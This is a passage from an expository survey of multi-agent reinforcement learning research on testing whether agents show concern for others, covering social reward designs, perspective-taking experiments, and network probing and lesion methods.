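The term that did most to save the orchard in Harvest was therefore the one that penalises an agent when others do better than it does. Someone who read only that the design improves cooperation could easily mistake those agents for caring ones. The guilt term, which penalises an agent for doing better than others, is closer to concern, but its weight of 0.05 is very small. In the corridors, if B makes the detour and A doesn't, A leads by 18 to 7.29. Guilt lowers A's return by 0.54, while making the detour too would lower it by 3.42. A would need a guilt weight above 0.32 before it made the detour as well.

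### Imagining oneself in another's place

These formulas need B's reward as an input, which a robot sharing a room with a cat doesn't have. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had the robot estimate it by projection. The robot learns an ordinary Q-function from its own rewards. After each step, the program constructs an imagined scene in which the robot and the cat have swapped places, and the robot's own Q-function rates that scene. A second Q-function, which chooses the robot's actions, learns from the target

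β × (own reward + γ × value of own next situation) + (1 − β) × γ × value of the swapped situation

where β is the robot's selfishness. At β = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. The designers supplied β, the means of finding the cat, and the imagined swap, which worked even when the cat was out of view. The robot learned which situations were good or bad for itself, and the program assumed the same held for the cat.

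In the test, the robot received 1 point for every step it survived, up to 500 steps. When the robot and the cat collided, their positions determined which one harmed the other. A harmed cat left the room, which removed the only danger to the robot. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer as a result. Less selfish robots learned more slowly, but eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat. A fixed penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also reduced the harm. That penalty is a social reward too, though it involves no empathy.

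In a second test, a robot and a human shared a room with nine batteries. The first battery an agent collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 points, whereas a split of five and four would earn the pair 7.4. Robots with lower β took fewer batteries, and the split was most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot ended up with less than the human.

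### When projection does harm

The human in the battery test valued batteries exactly as the robot did, so projecting the robot's values onto the human gave the right answer. Bussmann and colleagues note that projection can fail, because a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall socket and a cat does not.

Suppose a robot has learned to value being at its charging point at 10 and being near water at −10, because water damages its circuits. It shares a house with a dog, which is drinking from a bowl. The robot can leave the dog alone, or it can use 1 point's worth of effort to carry the dog to the charging cupboard and shut it in. The dog's values are the reverse of the robot's. With β at 0.5, and ignoring discounting, the robot's calculation is as follows.

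| Choice | Robot's own value | Value it projects onto the dog | Robot's total | Real value to the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dog | 0 | −10 | −5 | 10 |
| Shut it in the cupboard | −1 | 10 | 4.5 | −10 |

The robot shuts the dog in the cupboard at any β below about 0.95, and the less selfish it is, the more strongly it prefers to do so. An entirely selfish robot would leave the dog to drink, because carrying it takes effort and gains the robot nothing. Like the toddler who offers a sad adult a doll, the robot gives weight to what is good for another but is wrong about what that is. Testing the robot only with other robots would not reveal this mistake.

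One remedy is to infer the other agent's values from what it does. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, criticise Empathic Deep Q-Learning for assuming that both agents have the same goals. Their learner instead uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. A dog that keeps returning to its bowl would get a positive value for water. The learner then trains on

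β × own reward + (1 − β) × inferred reward of the other

Here β changes from step to step. The program compares how well each agent can expect to do after the learner's action. If the other agent would be much worse off than the learner, β falls and that agent's reward counts for more; β rises if the learner would be much worse off.

The researchers tried this in Pacman, where the learner played Pacman and the ghost followed a fixed program that chased him 80% of the time. Pacman lost 500 points if the ghost caught him and gained 50 for harming it after eating a power pellet. In the smallest maze, β averaged 0.27 for moves that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for moves that got Pacman killed. These values correspond to weights on the ghost's inferred reward of about 2.7 and 0.16. At the setting used, β should stay between 0.27 and 0.73 if the learner predicts the next state accurately, so its predictions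 for fatal moves were probably poor. The sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than the selfish one and also won more. The researchers suspect that always avoiding the ghost is an easier policy to learn.

In another test, a second agent was locked away from its food. Only the learner could open the door, and doing so reduced its own reward by 1. A selfish learner had no reason to open it, but the sympathetic one usually did. The inferred reward was 10.8 for the door opening and only 1.2 for the other agent eating. At the β of 0.29 that the learner reached for this action, opening the door gave it a reward of about 7.4 in training. It may have learned to value open doors more than the other agent's meals, and one could test this by giving it a door with no one behind it.

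Inferring the other agent's rewards requires assumptions. The program describes both agents' rewards with the same list of features, so if the list omits water, it can't learn that the dog is thirsty, however long it watches. It also scales the inferred values so that their total size matches that of the learner's own. This sets in advance how much the other agent's good counts against the learner's. In a second layout, the program inferred that the other agent disliked the learner eating. When the designers made β more sensitive, the learner opened the door more often but finished its own task less often.

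### Keeping another's options open

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoided guessing at goals altogether. They reasoned that most goals are easier to reach with more options, so they trained a helper to maximise the choices open to another agent, the leader. The helper maximises

C(0) + γ C(1) + γ² C(2) + …

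where C(t) is the leader's choice at step t. The researchers measured choice in three ways:

- the number of states the leader could reach within n steps;
- the entropy of the leader's position after n steps, which is higher when more positions are likely;
- the entropy of the leader's next move, which they called immediate choice.

Four equally likely moves give 2 bits of immediate choice, and a move the leader is certain to make gives none.

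The leader had learned to go for an apple on a grid, and the helper got no reward when the leader reached it. In one layout, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, and the leader got its apple. In another layout, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Helpers that looked far ahead kept out of the way, but some that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance. This kept the leader's options open, since a leader inside a dead end has few places to go, but it also kept the leader from the apple.

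In a foraging game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper trained only to increase the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained this way shielded the leader from its pursuers and did better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers suggest this was because the measure of choice gave feedback at every step, whereas the leader was rarely caught. In both games they calculated the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy, which a robot helping a person could not do.

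Rewarding immediate choice also has a drawback: a leader that knows exactly where it is going has almost none, so a helper could increase its reward by leaving the leader undecided. Apart from a small penalty for leaving the field in tag, these helpers had no separate reward to lose by helping, so their behaviour can't show how much of its own reward such an agent would give up for another.

### Whom the rewards cover

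A positive weight in a reward applies only to the agents the designers included, and in these five designs that is a short list.

| Design | Whose fortunes count | Who is left out, or counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | The partner, or in one group game the average of all players | Anyone outside the game |
| Hughes and colleagues | Other players who have less | Players who have more count negatively |
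| Bussmann and colleagues | The closest other agent | Everyone further away |
| Senadeera and colleagues | One agent whose behaviour the learner has watched | Anyone it hasn't watched |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | The leader | The pursuers in tag, whom the helpers obstruct |

Bussmann and colleagues suggest averaging over all the other agents, or counting only the one who is worst off. Either method would cover every agent the program can recognise as an agent.

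Two further designs vary the weight from one recipient to another. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, base theirs on kinship. In biology, *inclusive fitness* counts an organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, because relatives carry some of the same genes. Despite the similar name, it is not inclusive concern. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and its reward is

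r*(A) = r(A) + h(A, B) × r(B) + h(A, C) × r(C) + …

where h is the share of positions at which two agents' genes match. Agents with genes 1111 and 1110 match at three positions out of four, so each gives the other's reward a weight of 0.75. If helping lowers A's own payoff by c and raises B's by b, A gains from helping whenever h × b is greater than c. Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule.

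The researchers built 64 agents, one for every possible string of six two-valued genes, and had them all play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. Each agent could tell its opponents apart but couldn't see their genes. When rewarded only for their own payoffs, they all defected. With the kinship reward, they learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was above the threshold that Hamilton's rule predicts. For example, if helping gives the recipient twice what the helper loses, an agent gains by helping only the 21 of the other 63 agents that match it at four or more positions, and it has no reason to help the one that shares none of its genes.

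Each agent learned a separate habit for each opponent, stored in a table. A new relative would have no entry in that table, so the agent would have no learned reason to treat it as kin. In a second experiment, agents couldn't tell their opponents apart and had a single strategy for everyone. They lived in eight communities of close relatives, with some links between communities. Cooperation was more common with the kinship reward, and also when the communities had fewer outside links. A cooperating agent also helped any non-relatives it was linked to, but only because it couldn't exclude them.

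The other design, LASE, by Kong and colleagues, works through gifts. Each agent gives away part of its reward, and B's share of A's reward depends on how much B's latest action helped A. The program estimates A's expected return given B's actual action, then subtracts the average over B's possible actions, weighted by A's predicted probability of each. It divides the result by the gap between A's expected returns under B's best and worst actions, and by the number of other agents. Suppose A's expected return is 10 if B cleans the river and 6 if B picks apples, and A's predicted probability is the same for each. If B cleans, its share is (10 − 8) / 4, or half of A's reward. If A's predicted probability of cleaning had been only 10%, the share would be (10 − 6.4) / 4, or 0.9. If B picks apples, the result is negative and the program sets the share to zero.

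Two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a four-player version of Cleanup, one agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, and the other three gave it more of their reward than they gave each other. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, LASE groups scored about 0.80, while agents trained to maximise the group's total reward scored about 0.50. When a LASE agent played with three simple programs, it gave more to the one that always cleaned than to the one that always picked apples.

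Kong and colleagues describe this as empathy, but the formula measures what B has done for A and has no term for how B is faring. A gains from B's success only to the extent that B shares its reward with A. A gives nothing to a stranger in desperate need who cannot affect A's return. This makes LASE hard to exploit, but it also excludes the recipients whose treatment would reveal inclusive concern.

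### Social incentives outside the reward formula

Training can give an agent a reason to help others even when its reward formula doesn't mention them. Some of these reasons come from the rules of the game, such as the reward for joint captures in Wolfpack. In a snowdrift game that Kong and colleagues used, every agent gets 6 points when someone clears a drift, and the one who clears it loses 4. An agent that clears a drift while three others stand idle therefore gains 2 points, even though it looks generous.

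Researchers can also add team bonuses for practical reasons. To check that Cleanup was a real social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues needed some agents that reliably cooperated, so they gave them a small reward for the group's success, which they reported openly. But if someone later reused those agents and assumed they had been rewarded only for their own apples, their cleaning would look like public spirit that had emerged without a group reward.

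The rule for ending an episode is easier to overlook. Suppose A earns 1 point per step, and the episode ends if B dies. B will die in two steps unless A stops earning for two steps to save it. With γ = 0.9, ignoring B earns A 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while saving B and then carrying on indefinitely earns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A therefore earns more by saving B, even if it doesn't care about B. The replay comparison detects this if it runs to the end of the episode. To separate care from the pursuit of reward, a tester can change the rule so that the episode continues after B's death, then train A further until it has learned the new rule.

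When agents can fine each other, as in Cleanup and Harvest, an agent that leaves apples for the others may only be avoiding fines. The tester can remove the fines and see whether the agent still leaves apples.

Shared weights are harder to assess. Designers often use one neural network to control every agent because it saves computing, and Rosseau and colleagues propose this for their future work. Sharing a network does not necessarily mean sharing a reward. If training credits each action only with the acting agent's own return, helping in the corridors still lowers that return. But designers often train several networks and keep the best. In the corridors, a network whose copies help each other averages 14.58 and one whose copies don't averages 9, so choosing by average return favors helping, as a team reward would, even though no agent received one. Comparing replays of a single episode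 won't reveal this, so the auditor has to ask how the designers chose the final network.

The auditor also needs the agent's whole training history. Franzmeyer and colleagues took the leader in their foraging game from a pair that had trained on equal rewards, froze its policy and placed it with a new partner. Its readiness to forage jointly came from the earlier training. Designers can also build in concern without using the reward, such as by making another agent's need affect the agent's own drives, or by training the network to represent itself and others similarly.

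## Second check: whether the agent represents another's state

Once a tester knows what the reward covered, they can check whether the agent carries any information about how others are faring. If nothing in A's network varies with B's hunger, A can't adjust its help to B's hunger, whatever its motive. Nichols's account of concern requires some information of this kind, though perhaps only what a distress detector would provide.

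Most networks in these experiments carry information about others in a trivial sense, because the other agent's position is part of their input. *Modelling*, as defined earlier, also requires information about the other that its visible position and movement don't give. A tester can look for this in four steps:

1. Put the agent in situations where it earns more only if its behaviour depends on the other's hidden state.
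2. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read that state from the network's internal activity.
3. Work out how much of the probe's success comes from the other's position and movement, or from the agent's own plans.
4. *Lesion* the network by removing or scrambling the signal the probe found, and see which behaviour changes.

An agent can pass the behavioural test by using a shortcut, and a probe can find information that the network never uses. Lesioning a signal shows whether the network uses it, but this is informative only if the tester already knows what the signal represents.

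### Behaviour that depends on what another has seen

A good behavioural test pairs situations that look the same at the moment of choice but differ in the other agent's state. Suppose B's corridor has a closed box at each end, and B sees someone put its apple in the right-hand box. Someone then moves the apple to the left-hand box. B watches the move in half the episodes and is away in the other half, but always ends up on square 3. A has seen everything and earns a reward for waiting beside the box that B will open first. If A tracks only the apple, it always waits on the left and is correct half the time, but if it keeps track of what B has seen, it can be correct every time.

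Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) used a similar principle in an experiment with chimpanzees. When two chimpanzees can both reach a piece of food, the dominant one almost always gets it. The researchers put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in cages facing each other, with food between them, and varied what each could see. The subordinate got more food when there was a piece the dominant couldn't see, so it seemed to take account of what the dominant saw.

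Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rebuilt this contest on a grid. The subordinate was a recurrent network that learned by a form of Q-learning. The dominant didn't learn or act, but stood facing one of four directions with a 180-degree field of vision. A single piece of food lay nearby. The subordinate gained 1,000 points for eating the food if it was out of the dominant's sight and lost 1,000 points if it was in sight. The loss stood in for the punishment a real subordinate might expect. The subordinate also lost 0.1 points per step. Because the gain and the loss are equal, eating has a positive expected reward only when the food is more likely to be out of the dominant's view than in it.

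The researchers trained each agent for 20 million steps, on more than 20,000 possible starting arrangements. They tested all four combinations of egocentric or allocentric vision and movement. With egocentric vision, the agent received positions relative to itself, and with allocentric vision it received a fixed map. Egocentric moves included "forward" and "left", while allocentric moves included "north". Only agents with both egocentric vision and egocentric movement learned the task well. They ate the food in 93.38% of the cases where the dominant couldn't see it and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where the dominant could. Both figures are necessary because an agent that never ate would score 100% on the second.

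The agents that failed may still have known what the dominant could see. In a separate experiment that required no movement, Labash and colleagues used the correct answers to train networks to predict whether the food was in the dominant's view. Networks using the map passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while networks using the egocentric view reached only about 83% after twenty. At least part of the map-based agents' trouble was therefore in turning what they saw into the right movements. Failing a behavioural test doesn't show that an agent has no representation of the other.

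### Reading minds or reading geometry

Passing the test doesn't show that an agent represents what the dominant sees, either. The grid had no obstacles, and the dominant could see far in every direction ahead of it. When it faced north, it saw any food to its north, and likewise for the other three directions. An agent could therefore pass with four rules, one for each direction, that compare the dominant's position with the food's.

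Labash and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the chimpanzee experiments hid food behind obstacles and that the chimpanzees had no training on the task, while the agents trained for thousands of episodes. Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which is judging what another sees, from level 2, which also includes judging how it looks to them. Labash and colleagues propose calling their own result "level 0", meaning level 1 behaviour after extensive training.

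The objection applies to the chimpanzees too. A subordinate could have learned in earlier encounters that food behind a barrier is safe to take, without thinking about what the dominant sees. Every test of this kind has to give the subject some visible sign of the other's state, or nobody could pass it, so it's always possible that the subject has learned a rule about the sign. Even in the test with the boxes, A might have learned that agents who were away during a move go to the old place.

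One reply is that nobody, people included, observes minds directly, so relying on visible signs can't rule out representing another's state. What matters is how the signs connect to behaviour. Suppose there are four signs that B can't see something, and five ways A might profit from this, each in a different game. An agent with a separate rule for each combination needs 20 rules, while one that combines all four signs into a single internal signal, which then drives all five responses, needs only nine connections. The two can behave identically in training but differ when a new sign appears. If A learns in one game that a visor blocks B's sight, it can use this in the other four games at once if it has the single signal, but must learn it again in each if it has separate rules.

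Another reply is to use a test that A can pass only by drawing on its own experience. A tester can let A try on two visors, a red one that it can see through and a blue one that it can't, and then put one of them on B. A has never watched anyone act in either visor, so it has no rule about how agents wearing them behave. If A treats B as blind only in the blue visor, it has applied what it learned about its own sight to B. A critic can still say that A has learned a rule about blue visors and food, and no single experiment will rule out every such rule.

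The objection matters less for judging concern than for claims about theory of mind. An agent that can reliably tell from B's movements when B is hungry has the information it needs to help B at the right times. But a narrow rule may fail outside training, for instance with a dog that shows hunger differently. By the definition used here, the agents that Labash and colleagues trained don't clearly count as modelling the dominant, because the dominant's position, the direction it faced and the food's position were enough to determine the answer.

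### Probing the network

To look inside the network, the tester runs the agent for many episodes and saves the activity of its units at every step, together with B's true state at that step. In a simulation, the tester can look this state up. A linear probe for hunger computes

score = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + a₃h₃ + … + b

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the activities of the units, and the tester fits the numbers a and b so that the score comes out positive when B is hungry and negative when it isn't. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on episodes that played no part in the fitting. Using other moments from the same episodes would flatter the probe, because neighbouring moments are nearly identical.

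The probe should be simple. In the food contest, the raw input already contains everything that determines whether the dominant can see the food, so a powerful enough classifier could work out the answer from the input even if the agent had never done so. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activities it receives, so if it does better on a later layer than on the input, the network has made the information easier to extract.

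Labash and colleagues fitted linear probes at each layer of their four types of trained agent. In three of the four types, the probes reliably detected whether the dominant saw the food, although only one type performed well in the contest. Probe accuracy rose through successive layers, peaked around the memory layer, and fell slightly near the output.

### How a probe can score well on the wrong thing

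Suppose a tester records 1,000 moments, and B is hungry in half of them. B stands by the food door 90% of the time when it is hungry and 10% of the time when it isn't, so its position matches its hunger in 900 of the moments and doesn't in the other 100. The table compares three networks that A might have. The second and third carry a separate signal of B's hunger that is right 80% of the time wherever B stands.

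| What A's network carries | Correct in the 900 matching moments | Correct in the 100 others | Overall accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's position only | 900 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| The hunger signal only | 720 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 900 | 0 | 90% | 50% |

The first network contains no information about hunger beyond B's position, yet its probe gets the higher overall score. The third network also carries a hunger signal, but that signal is right only four times out of five, whereas B is hungry nine times out of ten when it stands by the door. When the two disagree, the best guess follows position, so the most accurate probe ignores the hunger signal. A tester who compared the first and third networks by overall accuracy would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the third contained no more information about hunger.

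The tester can remove this confound by holding position fixed, using only moments when B is by the door, 50 when B is hungry and 50 when it is fed. A probe fitted to such moments scores 50% on the first network, no better than guessing, and 80% on the other two. It is easier still to arrange the episodes in advance so that hungry and fed agents stand in the same places equally often. Movement and anything else A can see need to be controlled in the same way.

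The agent's own plans can mislead a probe just as easily. In the food contest, a successful agent approaches the food when the dominant can't see it and otherwise stays away. A probe that picked up only whether the agent was about to eat would be right in about 93% of the trials where the dominant couldn't see the food and 99% of those where it could. So some of what Labash and colleagues read from the later layers could have been the agent's decision rather than whether the dominant could see the food. Adding a kind of food that the agent never wants would separate the two. The agent would always stay away from that food, so a probe that could still tell whether the dominant saw it couldn't be reading the decision.

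Three further comparisons are worth making:

- The same probe on the raw input shows what was available before the network did any work.
- The same probe on an untrained network with the same inputs shows how much readable information survives by accident.
- The same probe on a network trained with the same inputs, but on a task where the other agent doesn't matter, shows whether learning about the other had anything to do with it.

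Testers also often shift the record of B's state in time relative to A's activity and refit the probe. This gives a fair estimate of chance performance, because each record keeps its own pattern over time and only the alignment between them is lost. But it can't rule out that the probe's success is based only on B's position. The shift separates the record of B's hunger from everything in A's activity, including information about B's position. A probe based only on position would do well on the real data and fall to chance on the shifted data, just as a probe that decoded hunger would.

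### Removing a signal

A probe shows that information is present in the network, not that the agent uses it. For that the tester needs a lesion. The simplest kind sets chosen units to zero while the agent acts. But networks often spread a signal over many units, each of which does other work as well. In that case the tester can remove one direction of activity and leave the rest. If v is a list of numbers describing the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activity is

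h − (h · v) v

where h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With two units at activity (4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), h · v is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. Subtracting 4 times v leaves (1.6, −1.2), which contains nothing along v.

Any large enough lesion makes an agent worse at most things, so the tester also has to remove an equal amount of unrelated activity and compare. It helps to measure something the lesion should leave alone. If removing the hunger signal stops A's help from following B's hunger, while A still walks to its own apple as quickly as before, then the signal was probably doing the job the probe suggested. If nothing changes, the evidence is weaker, because the network may carry the same information in another form. (Lesions of a signal that couples another's need to the agent's own drive are a different test and belong to the fourth check.)

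### From observers to participants

Early work on machine theory of mind studied networks that only observed other agents. As Labash and colleagues describe it, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) to predict how agents would behave on a grid. The network first learned what various types of agent tend to do, so it could then model a new individual from only a few observations. It passed several tests for theory of mind. But the researchers supplied the right answers during training, and the network could see the whole environment. It also took no actions and had no reward of its own, so the study doesn't show what an agent in the same world does with such predictions.

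Other researchers encouraged agents to form a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the parts of the world the agent can't see. If A can't see whether B has stepped on the plate, its belief state might give each possibility 50%. A common method also trains the network to predict what the agent will observe later. This can improve the agent's model of others, since they affect what it sees, but the added task trains the network only to predict well.

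Two recent studies from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) examine the internal workings of agents that both act and learn from reward, and compare these agents with mice. They apply the probing and lesion steps much more fully than Labash and colleagues, who did no lesioning.

### Chasers and explorers

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) trained ten pairs of agents on a 10-by-10 grid. One agent, the explorer, earned reward mainly for reaching new squares. The other, the chaser, tried to block the explorer and earned reward for colliding with it. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units. The network received the agent's own position, and also the other agent's position when the other was within a 7-by-7-square window. For comparison, the researchers trained other pairs that could not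 see each other and earned no special reward for collisions.

Over training, chasers learned to move toward explorers and keep them in view. Classifiers fitted to the trained networks could tell above chance when a collision was happening, and whether the partner was approaching or escaping. They failed on the networks of the comparison agents, but this is weak evidence because those agents never received their partner's position and could hardly have represented its movements. The researchers also fitted the classifiers for approach and escape only to moments when the partner was in view. The decoding therefore shows that a network that receives a partner's position keeps track of its movements, but not that the network infers anything hidden.

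The study mainly examined *shared neural dimensions*, which are matched patterns of activity, one in each agent's network, that rise and fall together. The researchers identified the patterns with the highest covariance between the two networks and kept only those whose covariance and correlation both exceeded the values from time-shifted data. Trained chasers and explorers had significantly more of these dimensions than the comparison agents. The control was better here because the researchers also let the comparison agents see their partners or the whole arena, and these agents still had almost no shared dimensions. The dimensions also did not arise simply because both agents were making the same moves.

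The lesion removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's activity just before the network turned that activity into an action. The lesioned chasers collided with explorers less often, kept them in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of random activity from directions that didn't overlap with the shared ones caused no significant decline.

This is good evidence that chasers used this activity for chasing, but it is less clear what the activity represented. The researchers chose the dimensions because they were correlated across the two networks, and information about the partner was only part of what they contained. All three measures also concerned the chase. If the lesioned chasers had still reached new squares as well as before, that would have suggested that the damage was specific.

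### Coordinated pokes

The second study gave two agents a reason to work together. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, first trained pairs of mice, separated by a transparent divider, to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other. If they managed it, both got water. The artificial version was a grid of 8 by 8 squares with a barrier down the middle. On each side were a poke location and a water location, which moved after every success so that the agents couldn't learn a fixed routine. Each agent's reward was

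4 × coordinated pokes followed by drinking − 0.5 × missed pokes − 0.1 × other steps

and a pair of pokes counted as coordinated if they fell within two steps of each other. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units, which received both agents' positions and both poke locations. The agents first learned to poke and drink independently, and then to do it together. No term rewarded an agent for its partner's drink, but, as with the wolves in Wolfpack, neither agent could get a reward for coordination unless the other got one too.

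Trained agents learned to wait when the partner was further from its port, standing still or moving back until both were about equally far from their ports. The researchers then removed the partner's position from the input. This greatly reduced the number of coordinated pokes in trained pairs but made no difference to agents that had learned only to poke alone. Agents trained without the partner's position learned to drink on their own but not to coordinate. A tester can apply this kind of lesion without first finding an internal signal. It shows that the agent needs the partner's position to coordinate, but not how the network processes that information.

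Jiang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the network's activity depended on the partner alone. Two agents that coordinate tend to be in similar positions, so a unit that tracks one will appear to track the other. The researchers therefore calculated how much of the variation both positions explained together, shuffled the partner's position in time, and calculated it again. If the share fell from 40% to 34%, for example, the partner's own contribution would be 6% of the variation. After cooperative training, this contribution was higher than before, and the agent's own position explained less.

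They also found two kinds of unit that became more common with cooperative training. "Hold" units were most active when the agent was near its port and the partner was still far from its own. "Proceed" units were most active when both were close. The researchers zeroed up to 40 units of one kind, starting with those that best fitted the description, and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units.

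| Units removed | Total pokes | Coordinated pokes | Missed pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Fell by 73% | Fell | Did not rise |
| Hold | Little change | Fell | Rose |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Removing random units still had little effect when the researchers removed enough of them to match the variation in activity that the other lesions eliminated. The contrast between the first two rows is the best evidence in either study that different units have different functions. General damage to the network would be unlikely to make one set of agents reluctant to poke and another set poke too soon.

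Even so, these units aren't a model of the partner in the sense used here. They combine two distances that the network can calculate from its input. An agent could hold back because its partner was far away without representing what the partner wanted or whether the partner could see the port. One could test for such a representation by giving the partner a reason to stay away that doesn't show in its position, such as having just drunk its fill, and seeing whether the agent waits less.

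### Why neither study measures concern

In the first study, Zhang and colleagues found that agents that chased their partners represented the partner's behaviour more strongly than explorers did, and that the chasers with the strongest representations had the most collisions. Mice that were more aggressive and did more chasing also carried more information about the other mouse, and pairs that spent more time attacking shared more of their neural activity. The researchers suggest that fighting animals have to watch each other closely. Shared dimensions also appeared in a task that rewarded both agents for meeting and in one where a "capturer" intercepts a "gatherer", so their presence is very weak evidence of how one agent treats the other.

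The cooperative agents are harder to judge, because everything that helped the partner also helped them. Jiang and colleagues found that after cooperative training, an agent's estimate of its future reward rose when the partner poked, but only if the agent was within two steps of its own port. From three steps or more, when the agent was too late to benefit, the estimate was no higher than in agents that worked alone. The rise doesn't show that the agent took pleasure in its partner's success, because a value estimate tracks the agent's own reward by design and would rise in the same way whether or not the agent cared about its partner.

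Two of the control experiments address the question more directly. In one, the researchers let one mouse of a trained pair drink freely before the session. That mouse then poked much less, although its partner couldn't get water without its help. This suggests that the mice had been poking mainly for their own reward, but the experiment doesn't show whether the sated mouse understood what its partner was losing.

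In the artificial counterpart, one agent received random rewards unrelated to poking or drinking, while its partner could still earn the usual rewards. The pair never learned to coordinate, even though the first agent had nothing to lose by helping. This is a poor test of concern, because an agent whose rewards don't depend on its actions learns hardly anything from them, and this one may never have learned how to poke.

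A more useful target for a probe would be a need that the partner's position doesn't reveal. One candidate is stamina in the game with the capturer and the gatherer. Both agents lose stamina when they act and recover it when they rest, and a gatherer that has run out can hardly move. If the gatherer's appearance doesn't reveal its stamina, a tester could train a probe to read it from the capturer's network, compare moments when the gatherer is in the same place but more or less tired, and then lesion the signal. Success would show that one agent models another's need. But the capturer earns its reward by catching the gatherer, so it would benefit from using that signal to pick the moment when the gatherer is too tired to get away.

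## Third check: what the agent uses its model of others for

If A's network encodes B's stamina, A could use that information to decide when to rob B, when to stay close to B for protection, or when to bring B food. To find out which use A has learned, a tester can keep the information the same and change something that matters for only one use, such as whether B knows anything useful, whether B is still learning, or whether B can retaliate.

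### Following an expert

An agent can benefit from another by watching it. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a game called Goal Cycle. A grid contains three identical tiles, and agents earn points by repeatedly visiting them in the right order, which they can't see. An agent always earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches. After that, it earns 1 point for each tile in the right order and loses 1.5 for each wrong tile. There are two possible orders, so guessing the second tile loses 0.25 points on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25).

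A novice could avoid guessing by following an expert on the same grid. The two did not share rewards, so the novice gained nothing from the expert's points and the expert had no reason to teach. Each agent's colour changed from red to blue as it collected points and went back to red after a penalty, so a novice could see which agents were doing well.

Novices trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made no use of the experts. In every run, they learned to visit one tile and stop, just as agents trained alone did. Ndousse and colleagues attribute this to the learning rule, which changes the network in proportion to the reward that follows each action. If a novice watches a useful demonstration but earns no reward in that episode, its network does not change.

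The researchers therefore gave the novices a second task, predicting their own next observation. This required a novice to predict where the expert would go, so it learned about the expert before that knowledge had brought it any reward. Most novices trained this way eventually outscored the experts, although some runs failed completely. The novices had also learned more than a particular route, since they followed experts in a maze when the researchers moved them there.

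The novices beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then following it once it had found the right order. Ndousse and colleagues call this a "non-cooperative strategy". When wrong tiles carried no penalty, the novices didn't come to rely on experts. A reward for the novice's own points is enough to explain all of this behavior. That doesn't prove the novices were indifferent to the expert's losses, because they had no obvious way to prevent those losses.

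### When the expert leaves

Ndousse and colleagues tracked one novice that could at first solve the game alone. After about 500,000 episodes, it had come to depend on the experts and avoided exploring without them. When the researchers changed its training so that it was alone in 75% of episodes, it recovered and ended up doing better alone than agents that had never trained with anyone.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, wanted agents that could watch a route once and remember it. They built a three-dimensional version of the game with at least four goals, rough ground and obstacles. The expert was a scripted program that knew the right order, and it came and went during training. To measure how much an agent took from the expert, the researchers used the score

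½ × (F − S) / E + ½ × (H − S) / E

where F is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, H its score when the expert leaves halfway, S its score alone, and E the expert's own score. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has F = E, H = E / 2 and S = 0, which gives 0.75. One that also remembers the route gets 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0.

In a simple world with four goals, training went through four phases. The agent explored, then learned to follow the expert, which brought its score for relying on the expert to 0.75. Next it learned to remember what the expert had done, and the score rose close to 1. Finally it learned to work out the order of the goals for itself by trying them, and the score fell back toward 0 while the points it earned kept rising. An agent trained without a memory, without an expert, or without an added task of predicting the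 expert's position learned nothing from the expert. Agents whose expert never left during training learned to follow but not to remember.

An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains why following depends on missing information. Suppose an agent sees everything relevant to its reward, keeps a separate value estimate for every situation, and earns a reward that the expert's behaviour doesn't affect. Reinforcement learning then can't teach it to follow the expert, because the expert's movements give it no new information about its reward.

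The best agents kept scoring well for several rounds of 900 steps after the expert left, although their training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps. Each game could be solved in two equally good directions, and in 1,000 trials every full circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. The agents also copied experts that demonstrated a wrong order, and kept making the same mistakes after those experts left. They had met only near-perfect experts in training, so Bhoopchand and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralisation.

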